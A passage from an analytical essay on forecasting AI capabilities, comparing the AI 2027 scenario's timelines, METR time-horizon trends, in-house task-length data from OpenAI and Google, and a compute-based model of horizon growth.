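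Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors grade the scenario's predictions themselves. AI Futures Project published grades for the 2025 predictions in February 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the actual pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, events that the scenario places two years after publication take about three. AI Futures Project expected an automated coder in 2028 if the pace held. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The update also reported that coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

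The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Greenblatt and METR's team had expected a much smaller speedup. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had put the probability of such an acceleration at about 4%. If METR's figures are right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can automate all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

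Zvi argues that the forecasters should have moved months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this acceleration. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up was 1.3 times or 3 times. A median that moves three years after a single assessment depends heavily on the most recent pace, as do the dates calculated from METR's table. The earlier dates looked too late because of this dependence, and if the speed-up turns out to be 1.3 times, the November dates may prove too early.

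### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

A forecast can also predict benchmark results correctly but be wrong about the work the benchmark is meant to represent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a November update showed how often the company's AI agents succeeded at research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used these charts to check what forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

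Naam calculated that agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

For comparison, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. The conversion gave task lengths of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the company's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. By the same comparison, AI 2027's task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

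If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, task lengths at OpenAI would trail the benchmark by about 20 months, because the 80% horizon doubles every four months at 15 ECI points a year. But Naam also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and shifting the forecasts later by a fixed amount won't correct them.

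Defenders of METR's chart can reply that the two sets of numbers measure different tasks. METR's task lengths are based on how long skilled people who are new to a project take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that upper limit, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three but not close it.

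METR has also listed ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin repeats several of them in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, the AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, few tasks require it to economise on a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin concludes that METR's chart is almost no help in predicting when AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, since scores on METR's tasks do track real improvements in coding agents. But the differences explain why a model can look much weaker inside a company than it does on METR's tasks.

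Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* raised the same puzzle soon after METR published its first chart. It asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if AI could already do hour-long tasks half the time. One reason may be that people underuse the tools. Another, which Understanding AI describes, is that tasks at work are often connected, and sometimes nobody has yet worked out what needs doing.

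OpenAI's figures have weaknesses too. The success rates may overstate what agents could do alone, since they leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, and more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed human help. The rates could also understate improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers gave agents more complex work as the year went on, so tasks of the same length may have become harder. Even so, success rates rose in several categories of difficulty, though agents still did little high-level planning.

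The evidence for a large gap is fairly strong, since the gap appears at two companies and remains after a generous correction. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker because it covers only four months, enough for just one doubling even with a four-month doubling time.

The gap still makes a big difference to the dates calculated from METR's table. If a 33-fold gap also applied at 50% success and stayed constant, AI would be able to do a month of a laboratory's own work about five doublings after it reached a one-month horizon on METR's tasks. That would move the date from February 2027 to May 2028 on the fastest trend, and from July 2028 to spring 2031 on the slowest.

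### Forecasting from inputs

All of these errors can occur in a simple forecast by date, which assumes that scores rise steadily by b/k points a year. Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in inputs, and k is the number of years that increase takes. A change in budgets alters k. A new training method can raise b or add points all at once, as reasoning models did. If better models speed up research, the pace depends on the score itself, so progress follows a curve instead of a straight line. If a benchmark differs from real work, b/k applies only to the benchmark. The start date determines which of these changes the forecaster averages together.

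Whether a recent acceleration will last depends on what caused it. An acceleration caused by faster growth in budgets should end when that growth stops speeding up, but one caused by AI doing research might continue. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speed-up.

One way to avoid some of these errors is to forecast the inputs first and work out capability from them. Whitfill and colleagues do this for METR's time horizon. Their model starts with

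Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is software efficiency and F can be any smooth function. For software progress they use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that each percentage gain gets harder as the software improves, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. At recent growth rates, settling takes only months.

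If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the growth rate of the time horizon is

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so within this model ε must have been constant too. A forecaster then doesn't need to know ε, λ or β separately:

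future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. It had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of OpenAI's models. To project future compute, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030 and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computation per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018. On these assumptions, compute grows more slowly than before, which delays a one-month horizon by four years at 50% success and seven years at 80%, compared with the past trend.

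The delay is longer at 80% because the horizon starts shorter, leaving more doublings to go when compute growth slows. Suppose horizons double every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away then takes 32 months instead of 28, a delay of four months. A milestone eight doublings away takes 88 months instead of 56, a delay of 32 months. A slowdown in compute growth therefore hardly affects forecasts for next year but can substantially change forecasts for the 2030s.

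The model passed its limited test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. A single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grew, to match the levelling off among the largest models, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Small differences in the fit can change a forecast by several years, as the start date does for a simple trend.

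Forecasting from inputs also means forecasting the inputs themselves. OpenAI's spending plans depend on revenue and investors, which are hard to predict. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and few people setting budgets in 2025 could have allowed for that. The forecasting model also assumes that new compute has an immediate effect, although developers need time to train and release an AI model. And because it predicts METR's time horizon, its forecasts are less informative about real work if METR's tasks differ from that work.

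A more serious problem is that the main version of the model leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues did this deliberately, and say the omission rules out AI systems driving progress through software alone. A variant of the model includes human researchers and assumes their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that variant, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring makes little difference.

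AI labour could make a much larger difference. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, then with the values used in that variant, research labour would have to grow by a further factor of about four each year, or almost sevenfold a year in total, to keep time horizons growing at the old rate. No company can hire that fast, but Anthropic's staff polls, though very weak evidence, suggest that the productivity gain from AI doubled within a few months, which would be enough if it continued.

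The main version of the model does badly on an early test, METR's assessment of Anthropic. Growth in Anthropic's capability index accelerated 1.9-fold without faster growth in training compute. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with the index, the model can explain this only through faster growth in experimental compute. With λ/β at 0.95, an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, that growth would have to rise from fourfold a year to about 50-fold. Even if the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold, experimental compute would have to grow more than ninefold a year. By comparison, OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold over two years, or roughly fourfold a year. Much of the acceleration must therefore come from more staff, AI assistance, or training aimed at the index's tasks, none of which the model includes.

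METR's 2025 paper allowed for such a change but gave no date. METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and by October METR judged that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration. This forecast has held up better than most of the dated ones, although people at Anthropic still direct the research.
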